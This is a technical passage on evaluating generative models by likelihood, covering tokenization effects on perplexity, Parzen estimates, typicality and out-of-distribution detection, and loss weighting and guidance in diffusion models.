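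Molecules show this clearly, because chemists have several ways to write the same molecule as a string. SMILES writes ethanol as CCO, and SELFIES writes it as [C][C][O]. Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, trained models with 32 million parameters on the same compounds in different notations. For each one they added up the NLL of all the tokens in a molecule:

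bits per molecule = bits per token × tokens per molecule

| Notation | Bits per token | Tokens per molecule | Bits per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES | 1.02 | 47 | 48.1 |
| SELFIES | 0.33 | 155 | 50.9 |
| SAFE, a fragment-based notation | 0.95 | 53 | 50.2 |
| SMILES with merged tokens | 1.86 | 25 | 46.4 |

Per token, SELFIES looks better than SMILES, with about a third of the negative log-likelihood (a perplexity of about 1.26 against 2.03). But a SELFIES string has more than three times as many tokens, and its total negative log-likelihood per molecule is 2.8 bits higher. Byte-pair encoding (last row), which merges characters that often occur together into one token, has the worst score per token but the best per molecule.

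The sum must include the marker that ends the string. Without it, the model's probabilities for strings of different lengths do not add up to one. The figure of 48.1 bits covers only one standard SMILES string for each molecule. A model may give some probability to other SMILES strings for the same compound, so the compound's total probability is at least as high as that of the standard string.

Likelihoods on different datasets are not comparable, even when converted to the same unit. The same kind of SMILES model needs 25.6 bits per molecule on MOSES, a narrow collection of drug-like compounds, and 51.5 on ZINC-22, which is much more varied. Balaji and colleagues attribute the higher figure to this greater variety.

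The amino acid is a natural unit for comparing protein models. Hesslow, Zanichelli and colleagues (2022), in *RITA*, trained models whose tokens are single amino acids and compared them with ProtGPT2, whose tokens can cover several. To make the perplexities comparable, they divided each model's total NLL by the number of amino acids before taking the exponential. On UniRef-100, a large protein database, perplexity per amino acid fell from 10.07 for the smallest RITA model to 5.48 for the largest, compared with 18.10 for ProtGPT2. The RITA models had an advantage on this test because they were trained on UniRef-100. But the largest one also had a lower perplexity than ProtGPT2, 7.95 against 15.05, on a set of protein families that only ProtGPT2 had been trained on.

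ProtGPT2's scores are suspiciously high, since guessing uniformly among the 20 standard amino acids would give a perplexity of 20. Hesslow and colleagues use the four-letter string ABBA to show that tokenization can distort perplexity even when it is measured per letter. A model that chooses uniformly between A and B has a perplexity of 2 per letter. If its vocabulary consists of the four possible pairs instead, the perplexity is 4 per token but still 2 per letter, as it should be. If the vocabulary contains both the single letters and the pairs, the string has several possible tokenizations. Scoring only A, BB, A gives a perplexity of 6 per token and 3.83 per letter, because it leaves out the probability of the other tokenizations.

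A trained model can learn which version its tokenizer produces, but Hesslow and colleagues suspect that this is hard for proteins, which have no word boundaries. They warn against reading too much into exact values, with some reason, since they had to withdraw a faulty perplexity comparison with another model, ProtXLNet, that appeared in an earlier version of their paper.

For ordinary text, the equivalent units are bits per byte and bits per character, the unit that Huang and colleagues used.

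### Parzen windows: a proxy to avoid

For GANs and other models without a likelihood, researchers once used Parzen window estimates. *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* (Bengio, Yao and Cho, 2014) describes the procedure. Researchers draw samples from the model, place a small Gaussian on each, and average the Gaussians to get a density. They tune the width of the Gaussians on validation data, and the score is the log-likelihood of test data under the resulting density.

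In high dimensions, few samples fall near a given test image, so the estimate can be far from the model's true log-likelihood. Theis and colleagues found that even for patches of 6 by 6 pixels, an accurate estimate would take an infeasible number of samples. They then checked whether the estimates at least rank models correctly, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The estimates ranked k-means, a simple clustering algorithm, highest at 313 nats. That put it above both a GAN, at 225 nats, and real training images used as samples from a perfect model, at 243 nats.

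The k-means "model" stores 10,000 cluster centres computed from the training images and outputs one of them at random. It gives no probability to any other image, so its true log-likelihood on the test set is minus infinity. It gets the best Parzen estimate because a cluster centre, as an average of similar digits, tends to lie closer to a new digit than another real digit does, and the density of each Gaussian depends only on distance. Unlike log loss, Parzen estimates are therefore not a proper scoring rule, since the true distribution does not get the best expected score.

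Bengio and colleagues proposed a sounder estimator for models that generate an image from hidden variables. It averages the probability of the test image over many sampled settings of those variables. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the result is on average a lower bound on the true log-likelihood, and it converges to the true value as the number of samples grows.

However, the new estimator can converge very slowly. For a deep belief network, an older kind of generative model, it gave −325 nats after 150,000 samples, while annealed importance sampling, a more specialised method, gave −57. The deep belief network ranked last of three models under the new estimator but first under annealed importance sampling. The latter tends to overestimate, so −57 may be too high, but a valid bound is of little use for comparing models if it is much looser for one than for another.

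### What to report beside a likelihood

- The total NLL and the unit used to divide it: pixel values, characters, amino acids or whole molecules. Readers can then convert between units themselves.
- The exact version of the dataset and the test split, any rescaling of the values, and whether training used augmented data.
- For images, the dequantization noise in training and in testing.
- Whether the figure is exact, a variational bound or an ODE estimate, with the number of importance samples and the solver's tolerance where they apply.
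- For sequences, the tokenizer, the treatment of the end marker, and how much preceding text the model could use.
- The spread over repeated evaluations. With a standard deviation of 0.005 bits per dimension, a lead of 0.01 is weak evidence that one model is better.

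## What a good likelihood does and does not say about samples

A correctly computed likelihood measures how well a model predicts real images. A model with a good likelihood can still produce samples that look bad, and it can assign a high likelihood to an abnormal image, although people often assume otherwise.

### Good scores with bad samples, and the reverse

Take a good image model p and a useless model q that produces only noise. Theis and colleagues combine them, in an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre, into a mixture that draws from p 1% of the time and from q the other 99%. The mixture's density is never lower than the part contributed by p:

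log [0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)] ≥ log [0.01 p(x)] = log p(x) − log 100

The mixture's log-likelihood is therefore at most 4.61 nats, or 6.64 bits, per image lower than p's. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that is about 0.002 bits per dimension, less than the standard deviation of 0.005 that Esfandiari and colleagues found when they repeated one evaluation. The difference is too small for a benchmark to detect, even though 99% of the mixture's samples are noise.

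The argument depends on how many values each sample contains, because the penalty per image is fixed while the log-likelihood grows with the image's size. If a loss of 0.01 bits per dimension would go unnoticed on CIFAR-10, as few as one in 1.8 billion samples could come from the good model. For a 20-token sentence, the same 4.61-nat penalty would raise perplexity by up to 26%, a noticeable increase.

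A model can also produce perfect samples and have a terrible test likelihood. One example is a lookup table that stores the training photographs and returns one at random. Adding Gaussian noise too faint to see turns it into a density model, but its density is extremely low at any photograph outside the table. Test likelihood therefore detects a plain lookup table, but not a mixture of 99% lookup table and 1% good model, which again scores at most 4.61 nats below the good model and almost always produces convincing pictures.

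The usual check for copying compares each sample with its nearest training image, measured by pixel-by-pixel distance, but a model that stored slightly shifted copies could pass it. Theis and colleagues cut a 28-by-28 window out of each CIFAR-10 training image and moved the window diagonally. In one of their examples, a shift of two pixels was enough to make a different training image the nearest one.

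A better test for both constructions is to compare the model's average NLL on its own samples with its average NLL on held-out photographs. The two averages are equal for a perfect model. If p scores 3 bits per dimension on photographs and the noise is uniform over 256 levels, the noise mixture scores about 3 on photographs and 7.95 on its own samples. A mixture that mostly returns exact copies of 50,000 stored images scores about 3 on photographs and 0.04 on its own samples. The test can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because a bad model may produce equal averages by accident.

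### How much the constructions matter in practice

Theis and colleagues do not conclude that likelihood is a faulty measure, because the noise mixture still works well in many applications. Suppose its task is to fill a hole in a photograph, and x is the visible part. The mixture's prediction combines the predictions of p and q, and the weight on p is

α = 1 / (1 + 99 q(x) / p(x))

With p at 3 bits per value and q at 8, each visible value favours p by about 5 bits. The initial odds of 99 to 1 for noise amount to 6.6 bits, so three visible values make p the better explanation by about 330 to 1. With hundreds of visible pixels, the noise model has practically no influence on the result. The same reasoning covers classification and denoising, and in compression the mixture adds at most 6.64 bits per image. Someone who only completes real photographs would therefore never see the noise, even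 though about 99% of the pictures generated from scratch would be noise.

Nobody trains such a mixture on purpose, and the evidence from real models is less extreme. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Gerhard and colleagues in which models with higher likelihoods also produced samples that fooled human observers more often. That study used small image patches and only models fitted by minimizing forward KL divergence. Theis and colleagues warn that the correlation may disappear with other objectives or even just a different set of models.

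Still, maximum likelihood training only weakly penalizes this kind of fault. Removing all the noise would improve the loss by at most 0.002 bits per dimension, while CIFAR-10 models can differ by thousands of nats per image. A better likelihood is therefore modest evidence of better samples among models of similar design with the same objective, and hardly any evidence between models of different kinds.

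### The most probable outcome is not a typical one

Judging a single image by its likelihood is problematic because the most probable outcome can be one that almost never occurs, as Theis illustrated with a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a typical sequence of 1,000 tosses has about 600 heads and 400 tails. Changing each tail to a head multiplies the sequence's probability by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the all-heads sequence is 1.5^400, or about 2^234, times as probable as a typical one. But its probability is only about 2^−737, while the sequences with between 550 and 650 heads together account for 99.9% of the total probability.

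The all-heads sequence has an NLL of 0.74 bits per toss, while the entropy is 0.97. Every sequence with 550 to 650 heads has an NLL within 0.03 bits per toss of the entropy, so it is in the typical set.

In high-dimensional continuous distributions, the point of highest density can also be unlike a typical sample. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but samples never resemble it. If an image has D values, each with standard deviation σ, nearly all samples lie about σ√D from the centre, because there is far more volume at that distance than near the centre. For 3,072 values, the centre's log-density exceeds that of a typical sample by about 1,536 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension. An unusually high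 likelihood therefore does not show that an image is a realistic sample. Beam search has the same problem, because it looks for the most probable text a language model can produce.

### Cartoons and blurs at the top of the scale

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler to see what the most probable images under a diffusion model look like. It starts from noise and denoises as usual down to a chosen noise level. From there it continues denoising without adding the usual fresh noise at each step, which pushes the image towards a peak of the density. The method is exact only for Gaussian data, but it worked well on real images. On CIFAR-10, none of 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy image had a higher likelihood than the sampler's result.

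The images were poor. When the sampler dropped the noise early, at a high noise level, the result was nearly blank. At moderate levels it looked like a cartoon, and at low levels like a blurred photograph. The cartoons had higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, even though the training collections of faces, churches and ImageNet photographs contained no cartoons.

Karczewski and colleagues then took 192 test photographs from FFHQ-256, a collection of 256-by-256-pixel face images, and blurred each one at six strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Over all 1,344 images, the correlation between likelihood and information content, measured by the size of the compressed PNG file, was 97%, and smaller files had higher likelihoods. Six-sevenths of those images were blurred copies, so the figure probably overstates the link among unaltered photographs.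 The blurring result doesn't have this problem because it compares each photograph with its own blurred copies.

Errors in computing the likelihood probably don't explain this. On CIFAR-10, the study estimated the likelihood in two ways, one for the random sampler and one for the deterministic sampler, and the two estimates had a correlation of 0.996 in one model and 0.999 in another. A more natural explanation is that NLL is a code length, and a picture with little detail can be encoded in few bits. Protein models likewise give low perplexities to repetitive peptides.

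### House numbers that score better than the training data

Many people had hoped to use likelihood to detect inputs unlike the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. A hospital that trains a model on chest scans, for example, would want a warning when someone submits a photograph of a cat or a scan from a broken machine. The obvious method, which Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994, is to fit a density to the training data and flag any input whose density is low.

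In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested Glow, a flow model, after training it on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. It scored 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. Lower scores mean higher likelihood, so the SVHN images had an advantage of about 3,300 bits each, despite being unlike anything in the training set. Images of a single constant colour scored even better, at 0.59.

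The same thing happened with an autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder, and with other pairs of datasets. A model trained on pictures of clothing assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and one trained on celebrity faces assigned higher likelihood to house numbers. Averaging five independently trained copies of Glow changed almost nothing, and the house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. However, a model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

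Nalisnick and colleagues explain the asymmetry through the spread of the pixel values. They analyse a simplified Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, approximate its log-density by a quadratic, and assume that both datasets have the same average image, which is roughly true. Using the measured variances of the three colour channels, they get

average log-likelihood of SVHN − that of CIFAR-10 ≈ (12.3 a² + 6.5 b² + 14.5 c²) / 2σ²

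The values a, b and c depend on the trained weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian noise from which the flow starts. Because squares cannot be negative, the formula predicts that house numbers will score at least as well whatever the network learns. SVHN "sits inside" CIFAR-10, with nearly the same mean and a smaller variance. To test the explanation, the team reduced the contrast of images from both datasets, and the likelihood of both rose. But the quadratic approximation is crude, and the formula covers only the simplified flow.

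Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, emphasise complexity. They took images of random noise and replaced ever larger blocks of pixels with their average. The likelihood rose at each step until each image was a single colour. Across a dozen datasets, the log-likelihoods of models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with compressed file size. Scoring images by file size alone would have detected anomalies about as well as using the trained network.

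The cross-entropy identity accounts for both findings. Applied to foreign data, it reads

average NLL of house numbers = entropy of house numbers + KL(house numbers || model)

A Glow model trained on house numbers scores 2.06 bits per dimension on them, so their entropy is at most 2.06. The CIFAR-10 model scores 2.39 on the same images, so its KL divergence from the house numbers is at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. House numbers score better than photographs of animals, even though the model fits them poorly, because they contain much less information. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on a 2022 version of this decomposition into entropy and KL divergence by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, and shows that raising the entropy of the anomalies makes them easier to detect by likelihood.

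### Likelihood ratios and the correction for complexity

If simple images score well under any reasonable model, the natural remedy is to ask how much better they score under a rival. Let r be a second distribution. For data that really come from p,

probability that r(x) ≥ k × p(x) is at most 1/k

Every x that meets the condition has p(x) ≤ r(x)/k, and the values of r add up to at most one, so p produces such an x with probability at most 1/k. For example, if a rival gives an image a million times as much probability as p does, the chance that p would produce an image with a ratio at least that high is at most one in a million. With the biased coin, no test for low likelihood would reject a sequence of all heads, but that sequence is 2^737 times as probable under a two-headed coin.

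Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor as the rival. A file of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−L, so the logarithm of the ratio is a subtraction:

anomaly score = NLL of the image under the model − size of the compressed file

Ren and colleagues had earlier proposed using a second network for the comparison. Unlike the compressor, this network needs training, and they trained it on randomly altered copies of the normal data so that it would learn only the data's background statistics.

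Researchers measure detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal image. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means that the normal image usually gets the higher score. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 when the anomalies were images of house numbers, and from 0.024 to 1.000 when they were constant images.

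Those results are slightly inflated because Serrà and colleagues compared the anomalies with training images, which a model tends to fit a little too well. The corrected Glow score also rated new CIFAR-10 images as somewhat anomalous, with an AUROC of 0.618, where 0.5 would be ideal. The correction helped little with similar photographs. With an autoregressive model, the AUROC was 0.535 for CIFAR-100, a related dataset of different objects.

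A later replication was much less favourable. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained modern flows on three datasets, used each in turn as the normal data, and compared several repairs. In the table, WAIC, a method by Choi and colleagues, trains five models and subtracts the variance of their log-likelihoods from the average. The last column shows the paper's own method, which does not use the likelihood. The bottom row averages the figures above it.

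| Normal data | Anomalies | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Typicality | WAIC | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.995 | 0.736 | 0.996 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.688 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
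| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.449 | 0.986 |
| Average | | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

The complexity correction helps when CIFAR-10 is the normal data, the case it became known for, but when faces are the normal data it makes detection worse than the raw likelihood does. The choice of compressor probably does not explain this. Bomatter and colleagues used PNG and the 0.950 came from FLIF, a stronger compressor, but Serrà and colleagues had found only small differences between compressors. The result also does not contradict the inequality above, which holds for data drawn from p, because real faces come from a distribution that the trained model only approximates.

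### Typicality tests

The coin suggests a different repair, which is to flag images whose likelihood is unusual in either direction. Nalisnick and colleagues turned this into a statistical test in their 2019 paper. For a batch of M images, the test computes

| average NLL of the batch − average NLL of the training data |

and raises the alarm when the difference is larger than random batches of held-out normal images would produce. The second average stands in for the model's entropy. In principle one should estimate that entropy from the model's own samples, but the team found that the training data gave markedly better detection.

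Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect anomalies whose typical set lies inside the model's. For single images, the test fails if the anomalies' likelihoods merely overlap with those of normal images, as they do for faces under a CIFAR-10 model. The table shows an AUROC of 0.421 for that case, which is worse than guessing.

The typicality test also flags images that are not anomalous. CIFAR-10 contains both intricate pictures and simple ones, such as an object against a plain background. Bomatter and colleagues ran the test on a mix of CIFAR-10 and house numbers, and the images it rated most anomalous were simple pictures from CIFAR-10.

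Tests on damaged CIFAR-10 images show the bias clearly. Raw likelihood detects added Gaussian noise perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but its AUROC is only 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for altered contrast, which means it usually assigns a higher likelihood to those damaged images than to undamaged ones. Typicality raises these two scores to 0.68 and 0.69. Across 19 kinds of damage, the average AUROC is 0.59 for likelihood and 0.69 for typicality.

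### Would a perfect model solve the problem?

Bomatter and colleagues report a dispute about why likelihood is poor at detecting images unlike the training data. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that the cause is inaccurate models, not typicality. CIFAR-10 has no photographs of house numbers, so a perfect model of it would give them a density of zero. On this view, better models would eventually make likelihood a good detector.

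Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, disagree. They doubt the premise that the datasets are completely separate, since the faintest Gaussian noise on either would make its density positive everywhere. Their main argument builds on the fact that densities depend on how the data are represented. If an invertible function f changes the coordinates, then in one dimension

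density at f(x) = density at x / |f′(x)|

An invertible change of coordinates f lowers the density where it stretches space and raises it where it compresses space. The new coordinates hold the same information, so an anomaly should remain an anomaly. Yet Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for almost any ranking of the data points, there are coordinates in which the density produces that ranking, and that changing one coordinate out of thousands is enough. A change of coordinates can also make the density the same everywhere, as in Theis's example of the exponential distribution, and then neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can flag anything.

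The coordinates of real image data are somewhat arbitrary, though not designed to mislead, because they depend on the camera's sensor, the image processing and the resizing. Le Lan and Dinh construct an example in which nearly all the pixels are blackish and spread evenly over a cube of colours with sides 10 units long. One pixel in 1,001 is white and falls in a cube with sides of 1 unit. The black cube has 1,000 times the volume and 1,000 times as many pixels, so both groups have a density of about 0.001. A third group, one pixel in 10,000, is a particular dark grey and has a density of 0.0001. Anyone looking at the picture would notice the white pixels and hardly see the dark grey ones, but a perfect density model would flag only the dark grey ones, because their density is lower.

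Ratios of two densities avoid this problem, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor. However, one has to choose the second density, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, spell out the guess implicit in the ordinary method of thresholding the likelihood. By a classical result of Neyman and Pearson, the best possible detector ranks inputs by the anomalies' density divided by the normal data's density. If the anomalies are spread uniformly, the numerator is constant and the ranking depends only on the normal data's density. Thresholding the likelihood is therefore optimal only for anomalies that are uniform in the chosen coordinates, and blurred photographs and house numbers are far from uniform in pixel space.

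### Detection by likelihood in 2025 and 2026

Järve and colleagues therefore trained a variational diffusion model on a classifier's internal features instead of on pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the model's density now distinguished house numbers with an AUROC of 0.933, and even CIFAR-100 with 0.865. A simpler method, measuring the distance to the nearest training examples in the same feature space, did about as well on house numbers (0.927) and better on CIFAR-100 (0.897).

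The method performed poorly on a harder benchmark, which used 200 ImageNet classes as normal data and similar photographs as anomalies. The diffusion model's likelihood scored 0.522, close to guessing, while a plain Gaussian fitted to the same features scored 0.709 and nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.816. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or badly tuned for this dataset. Good features evidently help, but they come from a classifier that needs labelled data, and the density model adds little beyond what a distance measure provides.

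Out-of-distribution detection with densities over pixels has hardly improved. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, applied the complexity correction to diffusion models and reported results comparable to the best generative detectors of the time. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, compared 13 detectors on the 12 possible pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and faces. Diffusion likelihood averaged 0.584. An input-complexity correction slightly worsened this to 0.576, while typicality reached 0.701. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that the repairs all base their decisions on one or a few numbers derived from the overall likelihood and ignore the rest of what the model has learned.

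The stronger recent methods still use a generative model but take information other than the likelihood from it. Bomatter and colleagues run a flow backwards to turn an image into noise. If the image is normal, its 3,072 noise values should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. They test this with two standard statistics, one for comparing the values with a bell curve and one for detecting repeating patterns. The likelihood misses such patterns because its Gaussian part depends only on the sum of the squared values, which stays the same when the values are rearranged. This method is the noise test in the table, where it averages 0.92. Its main weakness is large patches of plain background, which the flow fails to turn into proper noise even in normal images.

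DUO, the detector that Javid and colleagues propose, averages 0.897 on their 12 pairs, against 0.838 for the best earlier method. It adds noise to an image, restores it with a diffusion model, and measures the error. It combines this error with a measure of how strongly the network's internal features react to small changes in the input. The second measure is necessary because restoration error has the same bias as likelihood. Javid and colleagues prove that the difference in error between anomalies and normal data equals the difference in how hard the two are to denoise, plus a mismatch term that is never negative. A diffusion model can therefore restore anomalies more accurately than normal images if the anomalies are easy enough to denoise, just as simple images can have higher likelihood than normal ones.

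Scores on these benchmarks also depend on details unrelated to image content. Face photographs are originally larger than CIFAR-10 images, so one set must be resized to match the other. Bomatter and colleagues cite a detector whose AUROC on this pair fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the faces instead of enlarging the CIFAR-10 images, because it had been detecting blur. DUO's score of 1.000 with faces as normal data and CIFAR-10 as anomalies may need rechecking for the same reason. The method is much weaker when the anomalies resemble the normal data. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, it scores 0.657 on CIFAR-10 and 0.544 on faces.

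## Training an image generator: mode covering and the choice of loss

No network reproduces the distribution of photographs exactly, so the model with the highest likelihood tends to spread its probability too widely, over all the data and some of the empty space in between. Images from that space resemble nothing in the training set. Reweighted losses, guidance and adversarial fine-tuning can all reduce the number of such images, though they have drawbacks.

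### One Gaussian for two peaks

Suppose half of the data come from N(−3, 1) and half from N(3, 1), where N(m, v) is a Gaussian with mean m and variance v, and the model is a single Gaussian. Its average log-likelihood is

−½ log(2πv) − [average of (x − m)²] / 2v

The best m is the mean of the data, which is 0. The best v is the variance of the data, which is 10. The spread within each peak contributes 1, and the distance of the peaks from the centre contributes 3² = 9. The fitted model's density is therefore highest at 0, where there are almost no data. The model puts about 25% of its probability between −1 and 1, where only about 2% of the data lie.

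Minimizing reverse KL instead gives a Gaussian that nearly matches one of the peaks. Its samples all look like real data, but they leave out half of it.

| Model | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10), covers both peaks | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| N(3, 1), covers one peak | 8.31 | 0.69 |

The reverse KL of 0.69 is log 2, the penalty for producing one kind of data twice as often as it occurs. It would be about the same if the missing peak were 100 units away. The forward KL of the one-peak model grows with the square of the distance between the peaks, because the missing data lie further out in the model's tail.

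Statisticians call a peak a mode, so the first model is called mode covering and the second mode seeking. Both behaviours depend on the model being too simple to match the data. If the model were a mixture of two Gaussians, an exact match would minimise both forward and reverse KL.

*Explorative Modeling* (Gladstone, Ji and Du, 2026) points out that training a network with squared error to produce an image in one step is maximum likelihood with a fixed-width Gaussian. When many different images would be valid, the network's best output under this loss is their average, a blur that is the image equivalent of N(0, 10). More parameters or data would not help, because the network's output distribution would still have only one peak. Diffusion models mostly avoid this by generating in many small steps, with little variation among the plausible outputs at each step.

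### How the loss weights noise levels

A diffusion network trains on images with many different amounts of noise, and its loss is a weighted sum over noise levels. Write σ for the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1. Write ε for the noise itself, divided by σ, and ε̂ for the network's estimate of it. The part of the variational bound that depends on the network is then

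∫ [average of |ε − ε̂|²] d(log σ)

The integral runs over the logarithm of σ, so every doubling of the noise counts equally, and the range from 0.01 to 0.02 matters as much as the range from 0.5 to 1. At σ = 0.5 the network has to work out what the picture shows, while at 0.01 the noise is little more than one of the 256 brightness levels and the network only has to find the exact value of each pixel. VDM, which was built for high likelihood, uses noise levels from about 0.0013 to 12. On the logarithmic scale, a fifth of that range lies below one brightness level.

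DDPM, the 2020 model that made diffusion popular for images, uses the same squared error but weights it differently. It draws training time steps uniformly from a schedule that has few steps at low noise levels. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, convert the losses of the main diffusion models to a common form. With the usual constants in DDPM's schedule, the error at σ = 1 gets more than 100 times the weight of the error at σ = 0.01, whereas the variational bound weights them equally.

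Esfandiari and colleagues argue that such losses produce better images because likelihood is very sensitive to pixel-level statistics, while visual quality depends mainly on global structure, which forms at high noise levels. They cite earlier work in which models trained on 5-bit images, with 32 brightness levels instead of 256, produced better-looking samples.

Changing the weights does not change the ideal solution. At each noise level, the best estimate of the noise is its average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, whatever the level's weight. A real network cannot reach this ideal at every level, and the weights determine at which levels its estimates are worse.

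Xu and colleagues measured how far models fall short of a perfect denoiser at each noise level. Even a perfect denoiser makes errors, since different clean images can lead to the same noisy one, so they estimated the lowest possible loss at each level and subtracted it from the model's loss. On CIFAR-10, most of the models fell furthest short between σ ≈ 0.14 and σ ≈ 7.4. FID also reflected more than global structure. Among four models that all did well at high noise, those with better FIDs fitted *worse* around the level where training images start to be confusable, and better at somewhat lower noise.

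A new weighting based on this finding lowered the FID of a flow matching model, a close relative of diffusion, from 2.24 to 2.03. It lowered the FID of EDM, a diffusion model designed for image quality, only from 1.98 to 1.94. The correlation is based on only four models. Also, a denoiser reaches the "lowest possible loss" by memorizing the training set, so being closer to that loss is not always desirable.

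### VDM against EDM

Esfandiari and colleagues compared two good models, VDM and EDM, on CIFAR-10. VDM had the better likelihood but the worse-looking samples. Its negative log-likelihood was 2.64 bits per dimension and its FID was 9.37, while EDM had 3.21 and 2.02 (lower is better for both measures). Each image has 3,072 values, so the likelihood difference of 0.57 bits per dimension comes to about 1,750 bits per image. An ideal compressor built on VDM would need about 1,014 bytes per image, and one built on EDM about 1,233.

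The FID of 9.37 is Esfandiari and colleagues' own measurement, with a deterministic sampler. The published figure for VDM is 7.41, which would not change the conclusion. (Xu and colleagues' table gives VDM an FID of 2.49, but this appears to be its score in bits per dimension with data augmentation.)

Esfandiari and colleagues then combined the two models without retraining either. Generation starts with EDM and switches to VDM once the noise has fallen to a chosen level. The combined model is still a diffusion model and has its own likelihood. The table gives the noise at the switch in brightness levels.

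| Model | Noise at the switch | NLL (bits per dimension) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM only | – | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| Combined | 0.5 levels | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| Combined | 4.5 levels | 2.63 | 2.01 |
| Combined | 14 levels | 2.62 | 2.14 |
| Combined | 41 levels | 2.62 | 2.82 |
| Combined | 370 levels | 2.63 | 6.86 |
| VDM only | – | 2.64 | 9.37 |

Using VDM only for the last half a brightness level of noise recovers 0.38 of the 0.57-bit difference, or two thirds. The change to the image is too small to see and barely affects the FID. With the switch at 4.5 levels, the combination matches VDM's likelihood and EDM's image quality. Most of EDM's deficit in likelihood therefore comes from detail too fine to see. VDM's poor FID comes from how it denoises at high noise.

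The trade-off between likelihood and FID is therefore not inevitable. On the older version of ImageNet-32, the combination of EDM and VDM matched VDM's likelihood of 3.72 and had a better FID than either model: 6.58, against 7.38 for EDM and 9.85 for VDM. But it needs two networks, and the best point to switch between them has to be found by trial. Esfandiari and colleagues tested it only on 32-by-32 images, with models that work directly on pixels. With a single network of fixed size, improving one measure may still worsen the other.

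Improving the likelihood of a model that already produces good images may also not make the images look any better. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, trained several copies of a diffusion model and averaged their outputs at every denoising step. Averaging lowers the expected squared-error loss, and it also improved the likelihood. But on CIFAR-10, averaging five models gave an FID of 4.98, worse than the individual models' mean of 4.79 and the best model's 4.65. These FIDs are inflated because they were computed from only 10,000 images. During ordinary training, the loss dropped early and then levelled off while FID kept improving.

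Some researchers are moving closer to maximum likelihood instead. In *Likelihood Matching for Diffusion Models*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2026) object that the usual loss only bounds the likelihood and can therefore make poor use of the data. Their method approximates each denoising step with a Gaussian and trains both its mean and its covariance, which requires a second network. The switching experiment suggests that improving the likelihood this way need not make the images worse.

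### Guidance: sharpening at sampling time

Most image generators deal with unwanted samples after training, through guidance. The standard version, classifier-free guidance, requires a network that can denoise both with and without a label or text prompt. One network can learn both if training drops the label at random. At each sampling step the network runs twice, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

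guided direction = (1 + w) × direction with the label − w × direction without it

Each direction is an estimate of the gradient of a log-density, known as the score. Adding scores corresponds to multiplying densities, so the formula aims at a distribution proportional to

p(x | label) × [p(x | label) / p(x)]^w

Classifier-free guidance raises the probability of images that are much more probable with the label than without it, and lowers the probability of ambiguous ones. Autoguidance works the same way but replaces the unlabelled model with a smaller or less trained version of the main model. This moves samples away from images that the weaker model produces too often.

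Classifier-free guidance lowers the FID (lower is better) of DiT, a widely used diffusion model, from 12.03 to 3.04 on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, according to the comparison tables in *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Guidance also doubles the number of network evaluations.

Guidance reduces diversity in a simple Gaussian example. Suppose the images with a given label follow N(0, 1), all images together follow N(0, 3), and w = 1. Guidance then squares the first density and divides it by the second, which gives an inverse variance of 2 − 1/3 = 5/3. The guided distribution therefore has a variance of 3/5, compared with 1 for the real images with that label.

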